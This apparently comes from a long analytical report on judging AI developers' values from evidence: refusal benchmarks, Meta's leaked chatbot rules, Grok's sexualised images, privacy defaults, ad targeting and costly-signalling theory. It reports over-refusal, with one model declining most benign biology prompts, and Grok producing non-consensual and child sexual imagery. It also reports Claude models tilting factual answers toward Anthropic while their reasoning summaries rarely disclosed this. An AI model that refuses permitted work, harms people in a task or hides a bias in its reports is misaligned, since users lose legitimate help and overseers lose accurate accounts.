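| Self-harm | No encouragement or methods; the model points to people who can help | Similar, but users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help if nothing indicates a risk |
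| Politics | Persuasion for a general audience allowed; messages that target particular people or groups forbidden | Deceptive campaigning and voter targeting forbidden; Claude usually keeps its opinions on contested issues to itself |

OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. He pointed out that the five values often conflict, so OpenAI's rulings on hard cases reveal more about its priorities than a list of values does. He complained that many of the new examples were too easy to provide such rulings.

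Developers' written rules on biology are similar, but their models refuse at very different rates. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports 180 trials per model on prompts about biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6%. Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused 0.6%, and DeepSeek R1 refused none.

A third of the trials used benign prompts, and Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of those too, so in this test it hardly distinguished harmless from dangerous research. Its refusals are consistent with Anthropic giving very high weight to preventing biological misuse, but also with a crude safeguard that Anthropic had not yet refined. Mistral may care less about misuse, or it may believe its model is too weak in biology to help anyone make a weapon.

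The benign result comes from only twelve prompts, each repeated five times. How researchers frame a request can also affect the refusal rate more than which model they test. Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7% under one alternative framing.

On other subjects, developers seem to agree more. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares models from several developers on about 200 requests each. Together, the models declined about 95% of requests about violent crime, 92% about sex-related crime and 91% about suicide and self-harm, but only 47% of requests for specialised advice, such as medical or legal help. The requests covered 14 categories, so each model's rate in a category is based on roughly 14 answers. The rates also leave out requests that a service blocked before the model could reply, so a product that relies on filters may look more permissive in this test than it is.

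Models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), which covers nine languages, GPT-5.4 explicitly refused 0.06% of questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. OpenAI and Google evidently think people benefit from answers about their health, although a wrong answer could injure someone and lead to a lawsuit.

Developers differ more clearly on sexual content. xAI gave its image and video generator a "spicy" mode in 2025, while Anthropic forbids explicit material altogether. OpenAI was between the two. It wrote in its October 2025 Model Spec that it was exploring how to allow erotica for adults. Altman promised to allow it that December, but OpenAI then postponed the change. Because legal adult material does far less damage than a biological weapon, these choices probably reflect each company's market and reputation more than its view of catastrophic risk.

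A developer's legal environment strongly affects how its models handle political questions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encourages thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. Google's Gemini app, by contrast, still declined many basic questions about elections and politicians in early 2025 that rival chatbots answered.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) links some refusals to state control of information. Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, often refused even to classify political requests, but it classified comparable non-political ones. Chinese rules require chatbots to follow the state's line on politics, so these refusals are weak evidence of what ByteDance's managers would choose freely.

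### Different rules for different customers

Exceptions to a refusal policy can reveal more about a developer's values than the policy itself. To offer Mythos, Anthropic has to check who is asking, and OpenAI has to do the same for its programme for cybersecurity defenders. These checks cost money and turn away some willing buyers, so the exceptions fit a concern about misuse better than a plan to maximise sales.

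OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. A developer that applies such rules has to estimate users' ages and will sometimes restrict adults by mistake.

When anyone can buy an exception to a refusal policy, payment doesn't show that a customer has a good reason for a request. A developer that considers a feature harmful but keeps it for subscribers is probably giving revenue more weight than it admits, unless identifying the customers actually deters abuse. xAI made an exception of this kind in January 2026.

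### When Meta's internal rules became public

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. One rule allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, although the document forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Other rules allowed chatbots to help users argue that one race is less intelligent than another, and to produce false claims about public figures if the claims were labelled as untrue.

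Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples about children were errors that conflicted with the company's policies, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also admitted that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

The rule on children is unlikely to have been one person's mistake. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist. The document included a caveat that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal ones, but several departments had still approved a limit that Meta would not defend in public.

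Staff wrote and approved the rule, so an observer can rule out a training accident as the cause of the behaviour. The document does not include their reasons for setting the limit there. People who knew of the discussions told Reuters that Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. This suggests that engagement was a motive, but the account is second-hand.

Within weeks, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to stop discussing self-harm and eating disorders with them. In January 2026, it announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters. The pause reduced use of Meta's products, so it is better evidence of a change in priorities than deleting a few lines. But Meta acted after a public scandal, while US senators were demanding answers, so it may only have wanted to end the pressure.

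### Grok's sexualised images

xAI's usage policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children when, in late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women so that they appeared nearly undressed. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Some of the images showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

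xAI's first response was to blame users. Elon Musk, who runs the company, said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. The British government called this insulting, because it turned an ability to make unlawful images into a premium service. About five days later, after regulators had opened investigations, X announced that it would stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had made.

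The first images might have resulted from an oversight. By 9 January, however, xAI knew that people were using the feature to humiliate others, and it still chose to keep the feature available to subscribers. The decision was not purely commercial, because requiring payment reduced the number of images and made users easier to trace. But xAI could have switched the feature off for everyone, as it had once suspended Grok's text replies.

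The later restriction was also incomplete. In tests that Reuters published in early February, the Grok chatbot still produced sexualised images in most attempts, even when reporters said the people in the photographs had not consented. xAI's written rule had been strict throughout, so the safeguards it built, and when it built them, are much better evidence of its priorities than the rule is.

### A model that favours its maker

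The Meta and Grok cases involve choices that people at a company made or knowingly left in place. It is harder to learn about a developer from a leaning in its model's answers that perhaps nobody chose. *Value Leakage* (July 2026) tested whether models' own values distort their answers to factual questions.

In one test, a user is considering investing in an AI company, which makes sense only if the "AI bubble" does not burst soon, and asks how likely the bubble is to burst within five years. The researchers used three wordings of the question and, within each, changed only the company's name (Anthropic, Meta, Google, DeepSeek, OpenAI or xAI). They put each version to the models many times, and another AI model extracted the probabilities from the answers.

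Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower chance of the bubble bursting when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI, even though the question is about the whole industry and the company's name should not matter. The GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

To estimate how many answers were biased, the researchers used the median answer for other companies as a dividing line, so half of those answers fall below it. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% fall below it when the model's own company is named. That is 20 percentage points more, out of the 50 that could have moved, so about 40% of the answers must have shifted.

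The researchers then checked whether the summaries of the models' reasoning disclosed the influence. Claude's summaries often mentioned a conflict of interest, but almost never as something that had affected the estimate. In a significant share of the biased cases, they mentioned no conflict.

One of the result's possible weaknesses is that models sometimes treated the question as being about the particular company, in which case its name is relevant. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which a company's name appeared only as a tag on a tweet. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favoured Anthropic.

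The small number of wordings is a more serious problem. A critic who reanalysed the published answers to the bubble question found that the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI varied about fivefold across the three wordings. Gemini, which has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, also gave its lowest estimate when the investment was in Anthropic. Some of Claude's apparent loyalty may therefore come from a belief about Anthropic that other models share.

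In a third test, a user with an interesting job is offered a duller one and asks for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 sometimes cited a paper suggesting that people can make a dull job more meaningful. It did so in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. This difference is harder to explain as a belief about the company's prospects, because the user didn't ask for a forecast.

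The study is not a fair ranking of developers. The researchers tested most of their tasks on Claude first, so they were more likely to keep tasks that exposed Claude's biases. GPT models may also have scored well because they have no preference for OpenAI, rather than because they are better at keeping preferences out of their answers. Many of the biases were small, and none of the tests had high real-world stakes.

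### From a model's values to its developer's

Concluding that Anthropic trained Claude to promote Anthropic takes two inferences. The first is that Claude's answers reflect a stable leaning, and the second is that this leaning reflects what Anthropic wanted. An observer who is 70% sure of the first and, given the first, 40% sure of the second should be only 28% sure of the conclusion.

The second inference is weak here because Claude's constitution says Anthropic does not want Claude to privilege the company's interests when helping people. The constitution also describes Anthropic's mission at length and calls Claude central to its commercial success. A model trained on that text might come to favour Anthropic without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". OpenAI likewise said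 its current models did not yet fully meet its new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report citing Reuters.

Training has other effects that developers probably didn't want. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a small Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. A shortage of Punjabi training data is a far more plausible cause than a policy against Punjabi speakers.

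Anthropic found subtler differences in its own models. *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 309,815 conversations with three Claude models in 20 languages, allowing for differences in what users asked. Claude was warmer in Hindi and Arabic and more rigorous in English and Russian, so two people asking about the same business plan in different languages might come away with different impressions. Anthropic wrote that the values varied "in ways we didn't deliberately choose" and that it did not yet know why.

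A model's political leaning can run against its developer's declared aim. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it said leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted to remove such bias. But *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that two Llama models, including Llama 4 Scout, refused political requests more often when the user's profile suggested conservative views. For the older model, Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate was 1.6 times as high as for liberal profiles. Inferring Meta's politics from its models would therefore probably give the opposite of the right answer.

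Some developers also deliberately give their models different aims from their own. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, but not one the company wants its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI wants them to follow instructions within set limits, because otherwise the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone. Even a perfectly trained GPT model would therefore not share OpenAI's mission, though its obedience would reflect OpenAI's view of who should be in charge.

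A known leaning that the developer could correct but leaves in place over several releases would be better evidence. *Value Leakage* has been available to Anthropic since July, and it suggests that partial remedies are easy to apply. In one test, Claude graded answers and favoured those labelled as coming from an older Claude model, but a simple instruction to judge fairly removed the bias. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. If independent testers repeated the experiments with more wordings and still found a preference for Anthropic in these models, it would be harder to believe that the preference was accidental. The evidence would be stronger still if Anthropic had meanwhile corrected leanings that lost it customers but left this one, which could help it attract investors and staff.

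## What do the default settings for memory and user data show?

Someone always chooses a default setting, whereas a leaning in a model's answers may be accidental. When a developer adds a memory feature to a chatbot, or a setting that lets it train on conversations, it has to decide whether that feature or setting starts on or off, and most users never change it.

The best-known measurement of this effect comes from Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), which studied a large American company that changed how staff joined its 401(k), a retirement savings plan. Employees had previously had to sign up, but the company began enrolling recruits automatically and letting them opt out. Participation among recent recruits rose from 37% to 86%. Many also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. According to Chicago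 Booth's *Savings in America*, this often cost them money because they saved too little to get their employer's full matching contribution.

Madrian and Shea attributed the result to inertia and to employees taking the default as advice. According to NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, automatic enrolment raises participation much more than an employer's matching contributions do.

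Developers that run A/B tests can measure the same effect on their own users. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of users change the setting that lets the developer train on their chats, whether it is on or off by default. The developer can then train on the chats of 10% of users if the setting is off by default, and 90% if it is on.

A default can serve people's interests even if they never change it. Automatic enrolment in savings plans, for example, got many people saving who otherwise would not have. As with release decisions, what the developer gains from a default and which designs it rejected also help show its values.

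### Where the switches start

The table shows the starting position for an adult with a personal account.

| Chatbot | Memory | Training on chats | How long the developer keeps chats | How to opt out of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | On | On | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" |
| Claude | On, except for sensitive topics | On, though users can refuse when they sign up | Five years with training, 30 days without | Turn off the training switch in the privacy settings |
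| Gemini | On for supported accounts | On | 18 months, or up to three years if a human reviewer has seen them | Turn off "Keep activity" |
| Meta AI | Personalises replies; starting position unclear | On | Indefinitely | No clear method |

The details on training come from OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Anthropic's announcements. The entry for Gemini's memory setting comes from Gadget Review's *Google Gemini Gets Smarter (And More Private) With New Chat Features*. The entries for Meta AI and for ChatGPT's memory setting are based on how King, Klyman and colleagues interpreted the companies' May 2025 policies in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025).

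Users lose more features by opting out of training on some chatbots than on others. Someone who turns off "Keep activity" to stop Google training on Gemini chats also loses the connection to Google Workspace and the feature that lets Gemini carry out tasks in a remote browser. Google could have given training on chats its own switch, as it did for voice and video recordings from Gemini Live. The switch for recordings is off by default, so Google seems either to give more weight to privacy for recordings than for text or to need the text more.

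Deleting data seldom removes all of it. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory ChatGPT saved from it. Anthropic stops using a person's stored chats for training after they opt out, but *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that the data stays in models it has already trained or started to train.

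In July 2024, users of the social network X discovered that it had turned on, by default, a setting that let xAI train Grok on their posts and their conversations with the chatbot. Ireland's data regulator took X to court, and the company agreed to stop using data collected that summer from Europeans' public posts. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, describes a default that few users see, the trackers that report visitors' activity to other companies. Researchers at the Spanish institute IMDEA examined nine chatbots and found that pages shared from Grok sent TikTok a screenshot. Across the chatbots, 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active after a user rejected cookies.

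### What six privacy policies allow

King and colleagues at Stanford University studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents by starting from each company's main privacy policy, following the links to related documents, and opening an account with each chatbot to find any others. They coded the documents by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second researcher reviewed each person's coding.

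All six developers appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. The information was also hard to find, and the researchers had to read six documents for OpenAI alone.

Some of the findings rest on inference. Amazon's written policies did not cover training on chats, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in its chatbot. They also concluded that four of the six developers probably trained on children's chats. They inferred this for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI because those companies' policies did not treat teenagers' data differently. The paper is inconsistent about whether Amazon lets teenagers open accounts.

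A privacy policy also records what a developer permits itself to do, which may be more than it actually does. King and colleagues generally read "may train" as "trains" unless the company ruled out training. Lawyers often write such permissions broadly, so the policies are better evidence of which permissions a developer is unwilling to give up than of what happens to a particular chat.

### Anthropic's change of terms

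Anthropic was the last of the six to train on chats by default. Until 2025 it trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed. On 28 August, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that the company would train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans unless users opted out. The change covered only new chats and old ones that a user resumed. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for the Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

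ICAI's *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* describes the pop-up that existing users saw. The pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch, labelled "Help improve Claude", that was already on. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without turning the switch off accepted the new terms and agreed to training. Clicking "Not now" postponed the decision until a deadline, which Anthropic later moved from 28 September to 8 October. After the deadline, users had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

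For users who allowed training on their data, Anthropic extended the retention period from 30 days to five years. It kept the 30-day limit for those who refused.

The company gave two main reasons. The data would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It would also make the systems that detect harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. Keeping data longer would help with both.

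Both reasons are plausible, but neither explains why the switch was on by default. Anthropic described the change as "giving users the choice", but users could already choose. The new default changed the outcome for people who did not think about the setting. Anthropic could have offered two equally prominent buttons. It could also have offered separate switches for safety research and for training better models, since users had no way to help only with safety.

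On the other hand, Anthropic interrupted every existing user to ask, and some of them must have refused. A company that cared only about collecting data could have changed its terms, sent an email and left the switch in a menu. The design of the prompt suggests that Anthropic valued the data more than a neutral choice, but not enough to hide the question. Competition probably contributed to its interest in the data, because developers have already collected most of the English text on the public web, as King and colleagues point out, and rivals cannot copy a developer's conversations with its users.

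### Who gains from memory

Memory saves users from repeating themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* gives Anthropic's example of a user asking Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks, to draft an update for a manager. The user doesn't have to explain again who the manager is or how she likes updates written. ChatGPT can also use a remembered diet or location to search for a restaurant.

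Memory also benefits the developer by making it harder to switch, since a person who has spent a year telling one chatbot about their job and family would have to start again with another. Google's privacy notice covers chats that people import into Gemini from other AI platforms. Offering this import makes it easier to leave a rival, which suggests that Google thinks stored history keeps customers from switching. Memory can also help a developer choose advertisements. Its value to the user is uncertain, since it may have contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

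Having memory on by default benefits both users and developers, so it is weak evidence of whom a developer had in mind. The details of what gets saved are more useful. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reports on a study of 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved, and Werdmuller's *ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (2026) quotes the study's main figures. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without the user asking, 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user.

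The 96% figure means that OpenAI, through its design, decides nearly everything that ChatGPT records. This is less alarming than it sounds, since a memory that people had to dictate would save them little effort. But users can correct the record only if they can see it, and OpenAI says the summary it shows them may leave out details that ChatGPT still uses.

Developers handle sensitive subjects differently. By default, Claude does not remember anything about a user's health, race, religion, politics or gender identity. Users can switch these topics on, and Claude then shows a notice whenever it saves something about them. It never stores criminal history or immigration status. Google, by contrast, says Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalise its answers when memory is on, and OpenAI warns that such information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if a user shares it.

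Anthropic's default makes Claude slightly less useful. Anthropic's own example is a gluten allergy, which Claude ought to consider when it suggests recipes. That Anthropic accepts this loss is some evidence that it puts privacy first here. However, European law gives special protection to most of the subjects the default covers, so one cautious setting for everyone may also have been the cheapest way to comply.

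### Advertising based on chats

On 1 October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the advertisements and posts they see. Fortune (2025) reported that people could opt out only by not using Meta AI. Meta said the change would show people more of what interests them, so someone who chats about hiking might see more about hiking. It promised not to use conversations about religion, health, sexual orientation or politics for advertising, according to Storyboard18's *Meta to use AI chats to power ads, starting December 16*.

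The lack of an opt-out suggests that Meta expected enough people to use one to affect its revenue, or that it did not think their objections justified building one. If the change were mainly a service to users, Meta would have had little reason to deny them that choice, since people who like relevant advertisements would have left the setting on.

EPIC, an American privacy group, also objected to how Meta disclosed this use of the chats. The disclosure came two years after Meta launched its AI features in September 2023. Meta's email to users referred only to "your interactions with AIs", which many might not have understood to mean their private conversations with a chatbot.

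OpenAI made more promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January before it introduced advertising. It said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them data, and that users could turn off personalisation and would always have a way to avoid advertisements. It also said that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and put trust before revenue.

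OpenAI began showing ads to adults on its Free and Go plans in the United States on 9 February, and by August it had expanded to countries including Britain, Brazil and Japan. It has kept some promises in ways that cost it money. *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a free version without ads, though users get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. OpenAI also does not show ads next to conversations about health or politics, where they would probably be lucrative.

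Other developments help show how much the promises covered. OpenAI told users in an email on 30 April that it would share data such as cookie IDs and email addresses with partners to promote its own products on other platforms. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that WIRED found the setting already on in two free accounts but not in paying ones. In October, the news site 404 Media bought ads in ChatGPT to see how they worked. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), advertisers can upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers and target the ChatGPT users on those lists.

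None of this clearly breaks a promise. OpenAI says it does not share chats with advertisers and usually deletes uploaded lists within 24 hours. It also says an advertiser can target a list only if it matches at least 25,000 users, and cannot see who they are. That minimum is consistent with OpenAI's earlier promise to prevent narrow targeting. But users who read "private from advertisers" may not have expected a company that already had their phone number to reach them inside ChatGPT.

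The promise about time spent is also narrow, because OpenAI could keep it and still pursue daily users, the measure that advertisers care about. A person who opens ChatGPT for one minute every day counts towards the daily-user goal in the company's "Code Orange" memo.

In the American test, OpenAI chose advertisements partly by users' past chats, but users could turn this off, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). In Europe, by contrast, OpenAI's policy requires it to get a user's consent before personalising advertisements, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *ChatGPT-Werbung*. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that users who decline get advertisements based on the current topic, their rough location and their device.

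Meta likewise left the European Union, Britain and South Korea out of its change, as The Independent's *Meta to target ads based on your conversations with its AI chatbot* reports. The difference in law is a much better explanation than a difference in benefit to users, since Europeans probably benefit from personalised advertisements at least as much as Americans do. Each company's American settings therefore reveal more about its priorities, because American law allows more.

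### The same developer with two kinds of customer

Developers also treat businesses differently from individuals, often with the same underlying model.

| Developer | Personal accounts | Business accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Trains on chats by default | Does not train on chats by default |
| Anthropic | Training switch starts on; memory starts on | Exempt from the 2025 change; memory stays off until each person turns it on |
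| Google | The user controls storage and deletion | The employer's administrator controls them |

King and colleagues describe this as a two-tier system in which paying customers get privacy by default, but payment alone does not explain the difference. OpenAI trains by default on the chats of people who pay $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro, and Anthropic's 2025 change covered its paid Pro and Max plans. Businesses differ from individual customers, who can only accept the terms or leave, because a business can have a lawyer read the terms, demand changes and take hundreds of accounts elsewhere.

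The law requires this difference in some cases. OpenAI turns off its newest form of memory by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare because the feature falls outside the agreement that American law requires before a company handles patients' records. But OpenAI also promises not to train by default on data from its ordinary Business plan and its API, whatever the customer's industry. A design studio with three employees gets this protection for its logos, while a patient who describes an illness to ChatGPT from a personal account has to opt out of training.

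Contracts are a weaker defence, because the developer helps to write them. If businesses can insist on a clause against training and individuals cannot, the contract reflects their difference in bargaining power. A better argument is that leaks of business data do more damage. A model that repeated one company's source code to a rival could ruin the customer and lead to a lawsuit. Still, many personal chats are at least as sensitive to the people who wrote them. The pattern fits a developer that protects data according to how much it would lose by failing to protect it.

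Customers with bargaining power do not always get the data terms they want. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* explains that some business customers had agreements under which the company kept none of their data. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required that everything sent to or received from its Mythos-class models, on every platform, be stored for 30 days so that it could check for misuse. Anthropic already kept consumers' chats for at least that long, so the burden fell on the customers with the most power to object. This is good evidence that Anthropic puts monitoring its most dangerous models above what those customers want, although businesses that wanted the best model may have had few alternatives.

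### Signs that a default is for the user

A developer could show that memory helps people by publishing a trial that gives memory to a random half of new users. The trial would measure whether those users finished tasks faster, made fewer corrections, and still wanted memory after seeing everything the chatbot had stored. How often people return would not show that memory helps them, because they also return when leaving is difficult. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that advertising had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but it did not publish the figures or the questions behind them.

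For training, the most useful number is how much the default raises the share of users who agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of users agree when they choose between two equal buttons, and 85% agree when the switch starts on. The developer then gets the data of 45% of its users only because of the design. If the two shares were nearly the same, the default would match what people want. Anthropic must know how many people left its switch on in 2025, and it could test a two-button screen on a small sample at little cost.

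A default would be stronger evidence still if the developer gave up revenue to keep it. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show advertisements, although advertising is its main business. It is giving up revenue for now, but it promises only to tell users if this changes, and it may be waiting until more of them depend on Gemini. The policy will be better evidence of Google's priorities if Google keeps it after OpenAI and Meta have shown how much money such advertisements make. OpenAI could provide similar evidence by asking Americans for consent before personalising their advertisements, as it does in Europe, even though no US law requires this.

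## Which artifacts are the most reliable evidence?

A default that protects privacy is stronger evidence that a developer values privacy if it reduces the developer's revenue, because a developer that did not care about privacy would have little reason to choose it. Observers can assess any artifact the same way by estimating its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the artifact is if the developer holds a particular value than if it does not.

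### A mission and a refusal compared

Suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether a developer gives great weight to preventing misuse of its models. Each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio. The table uses invented probabilities.

| Evidence | Probability if the developer holds the value | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Updated probability that it holds the value |
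| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishes a mission to benefit humanity | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 51% |
| Publishes no such mission | 2% | 5% | 0.4 | 29% |
| Refuses a lucrative contract over misuse | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% |
| Accepts such a contract | 70% | 97% | 0.72 | 42% |

Nearly every developer would publish the mission statement, so reading it hardly changes the observer's estimate, though its absence would be more informative. Refusing the contract raises the probability that the developer cares about misuse to 91%, because few developers would refuse and most that did would care. Accepting it is only weak evidence of indifference, since in this example most developers that care would accept it too.

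A sceptic who started at 10% would reach only 53% after the refusal, so two people can agree about the strength of the evidence and still disagree about the developer.

An observer can multiply the likelihood ratios of several artifacts only if each adds new evidence. If the developer refuses the contract and then publishes a blog post about it, the post adds almost no evidence, because nearly any developer that refused would announce it. A system card, a launch post and an interview about the same release may likewise be three accounts of one decision.

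The hardest probability to estimate is that a developer without the value would produce the same artifact. Such a developer might care only about revenue, or it might badly want to look careful, in which case it would produce many more reassuring artifacts. Like other inferences from choices, the test also cannot distinguish a developer's values from its beliefs.

### When a cost is informative

A refusal is strong evidence partly because it is expensive, but an expensive act can distinguish between groups only if it costs them different amounts. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates this with an employer who cannot tell two groups of workers apart. Workers in one group produce 1 unit of value and those in the other produce 2. Education does not change what anyone produces, but an amount *y* of it costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y* ÷ 2.

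The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will not bother to study if

1 > 2 − *y*\*

and the more productive ones will study if

2 − *y*\* ÷ 2 > 1

Both conditions hold when *y*\* is between 1 and 2. If the employer asks for 1.5, studying leaves a less productive worker with 0.5 and a more productive worker with 1.25. Either would get 1 without studying, so only the more productive worker studies. The employer learns nothing from a worker's education if it asks for only 0.5, because everyone studies, or if it asks for 3, because nobody does.

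A costly signal distinguishes two types of actor only if sending it is worthwhile for one type and not for the other. Sponsoring a safety conference for $10 million does not meet this condition if every rich developer pays the same and gets the same goodwill in return.

Developers may also pay the same price for an act and differ in what they gain from it, which can separate them just as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that postponing a launch costs any developer $100 million and that a reputation for caution brings it $60 million in sales and recruitment. A careful developer also counts the harm it avoids as worth $70 million. It comes out $30 million ahead by waiting, while an indifferent developer would lose $40 million. The delay is informative as long as

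reputation gain < cost < reputation gain + value placed on the harm avoided

If the reputation gain rises to $120 million, both developers will wait, and an observer can no longer tell them apart.

Spence pointed out that people who get an education need not think of themselves as signalling. Likewise, a developer can limit a product for its own reasons, without expecting anyone to notice, and still send a signal. Spence also distinguished signals, which people can alter, from indices, which they cannot. A developer's source of revenue is the closest thing it has to an index, because the developer cannot change it quickly. Meta, for example, cannot easily hide its dependence on advertising, but that dependence reveals its incentives more than its values.

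The job seekers in Spence's signaling model look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, but the main AI developers are few and release models repeatedly. They therefore have reputations to lose, so even a statement that takes little effort to make can carry some information.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes four mechanisms for costly signals in AI, which differ in when the actor bears the cost. An actor can tie its hands with a public promise, which is costly only if broken. It can sink costs at the outset, for example by building test facilities, or pay in instalments, as with continuing checks on a system. It can also take on reducible costs, which it pays at first but can recover later, for instance by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

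Recurring spending is especially useful evidence of a developer's current priorities. A developer that built a testing centre in 2023 showed what it cared about then. One that runs expensive filters on every conversation could stop at any time, so continuing shows that it still considers them worth the money. Spending that a developer expects to recover is weaker evidence, because it may simply be a good investment.

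Even a well-chosen signal can become out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and it identifies two problems that also apply to companies. How an actor behaves under today's constraints may be a poor guide to how it would behave with far more power and far more to gain. The people in charge, or their aims, may also change. A developer that gave up a $200 million contract has shown roughly that it valued its limits above that sum at the time. This does not show that it would give up $20 billion, or that its next chief executive would give up any revenue to keep those limits.

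### Five criteria and a ranking

Five criteria help an observer estimate a likelihood ratio without inventing probabilities:

- Cost to the developer, in money, time or competitive position.
- Closeness to the actual decision. A rule that managers applied on the day of a launch is closer than an essay about their philosophy.
- Independence from public relations, which depends on who wrote the artifact and for which readers.
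- Verifiability, meaning whether outsiders can confirm that the artifact is genuine and that the developer acted on it.
- Resistance to staging. An artifact resists staging if a developer without the value would find it hard or unprofitable to produce.

The next table applies them to ten kinds of artifact, starting with the most reliable. The ratings are judgements about typical cases.

| Artifact | Cost | Closeness | Independence from public relations | Verifiability | Resistance to staging |
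| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal documents from lawsuits or leaks | Low to write, often high once public | High | High | Medium | High |
| Release decisions | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training rewards | Medium | High | High | Low | High |
| Launch rules | High if they stop a launch | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Defaults | Medium | High | Medium | High | Medium |
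| Refusals | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Published tests | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Safety frameworks | Low until a model nears a limit | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Spending on safety | High | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Missions | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Internal documents are the most reliable evidence because staff usually write them to get a decision made, without expecting the public to read them. However, the documents that become public are a biased sample, because opposing lawyers and reporters look for the most damaging pages. An ugly memo may surface even from a developer that usually behaves well. A document is stronger evidence if senior people approved it and the company acted on it. A memo in which one engineer proposes something reckless shows little about the company's values if the engineer's manager rejected the proposal.

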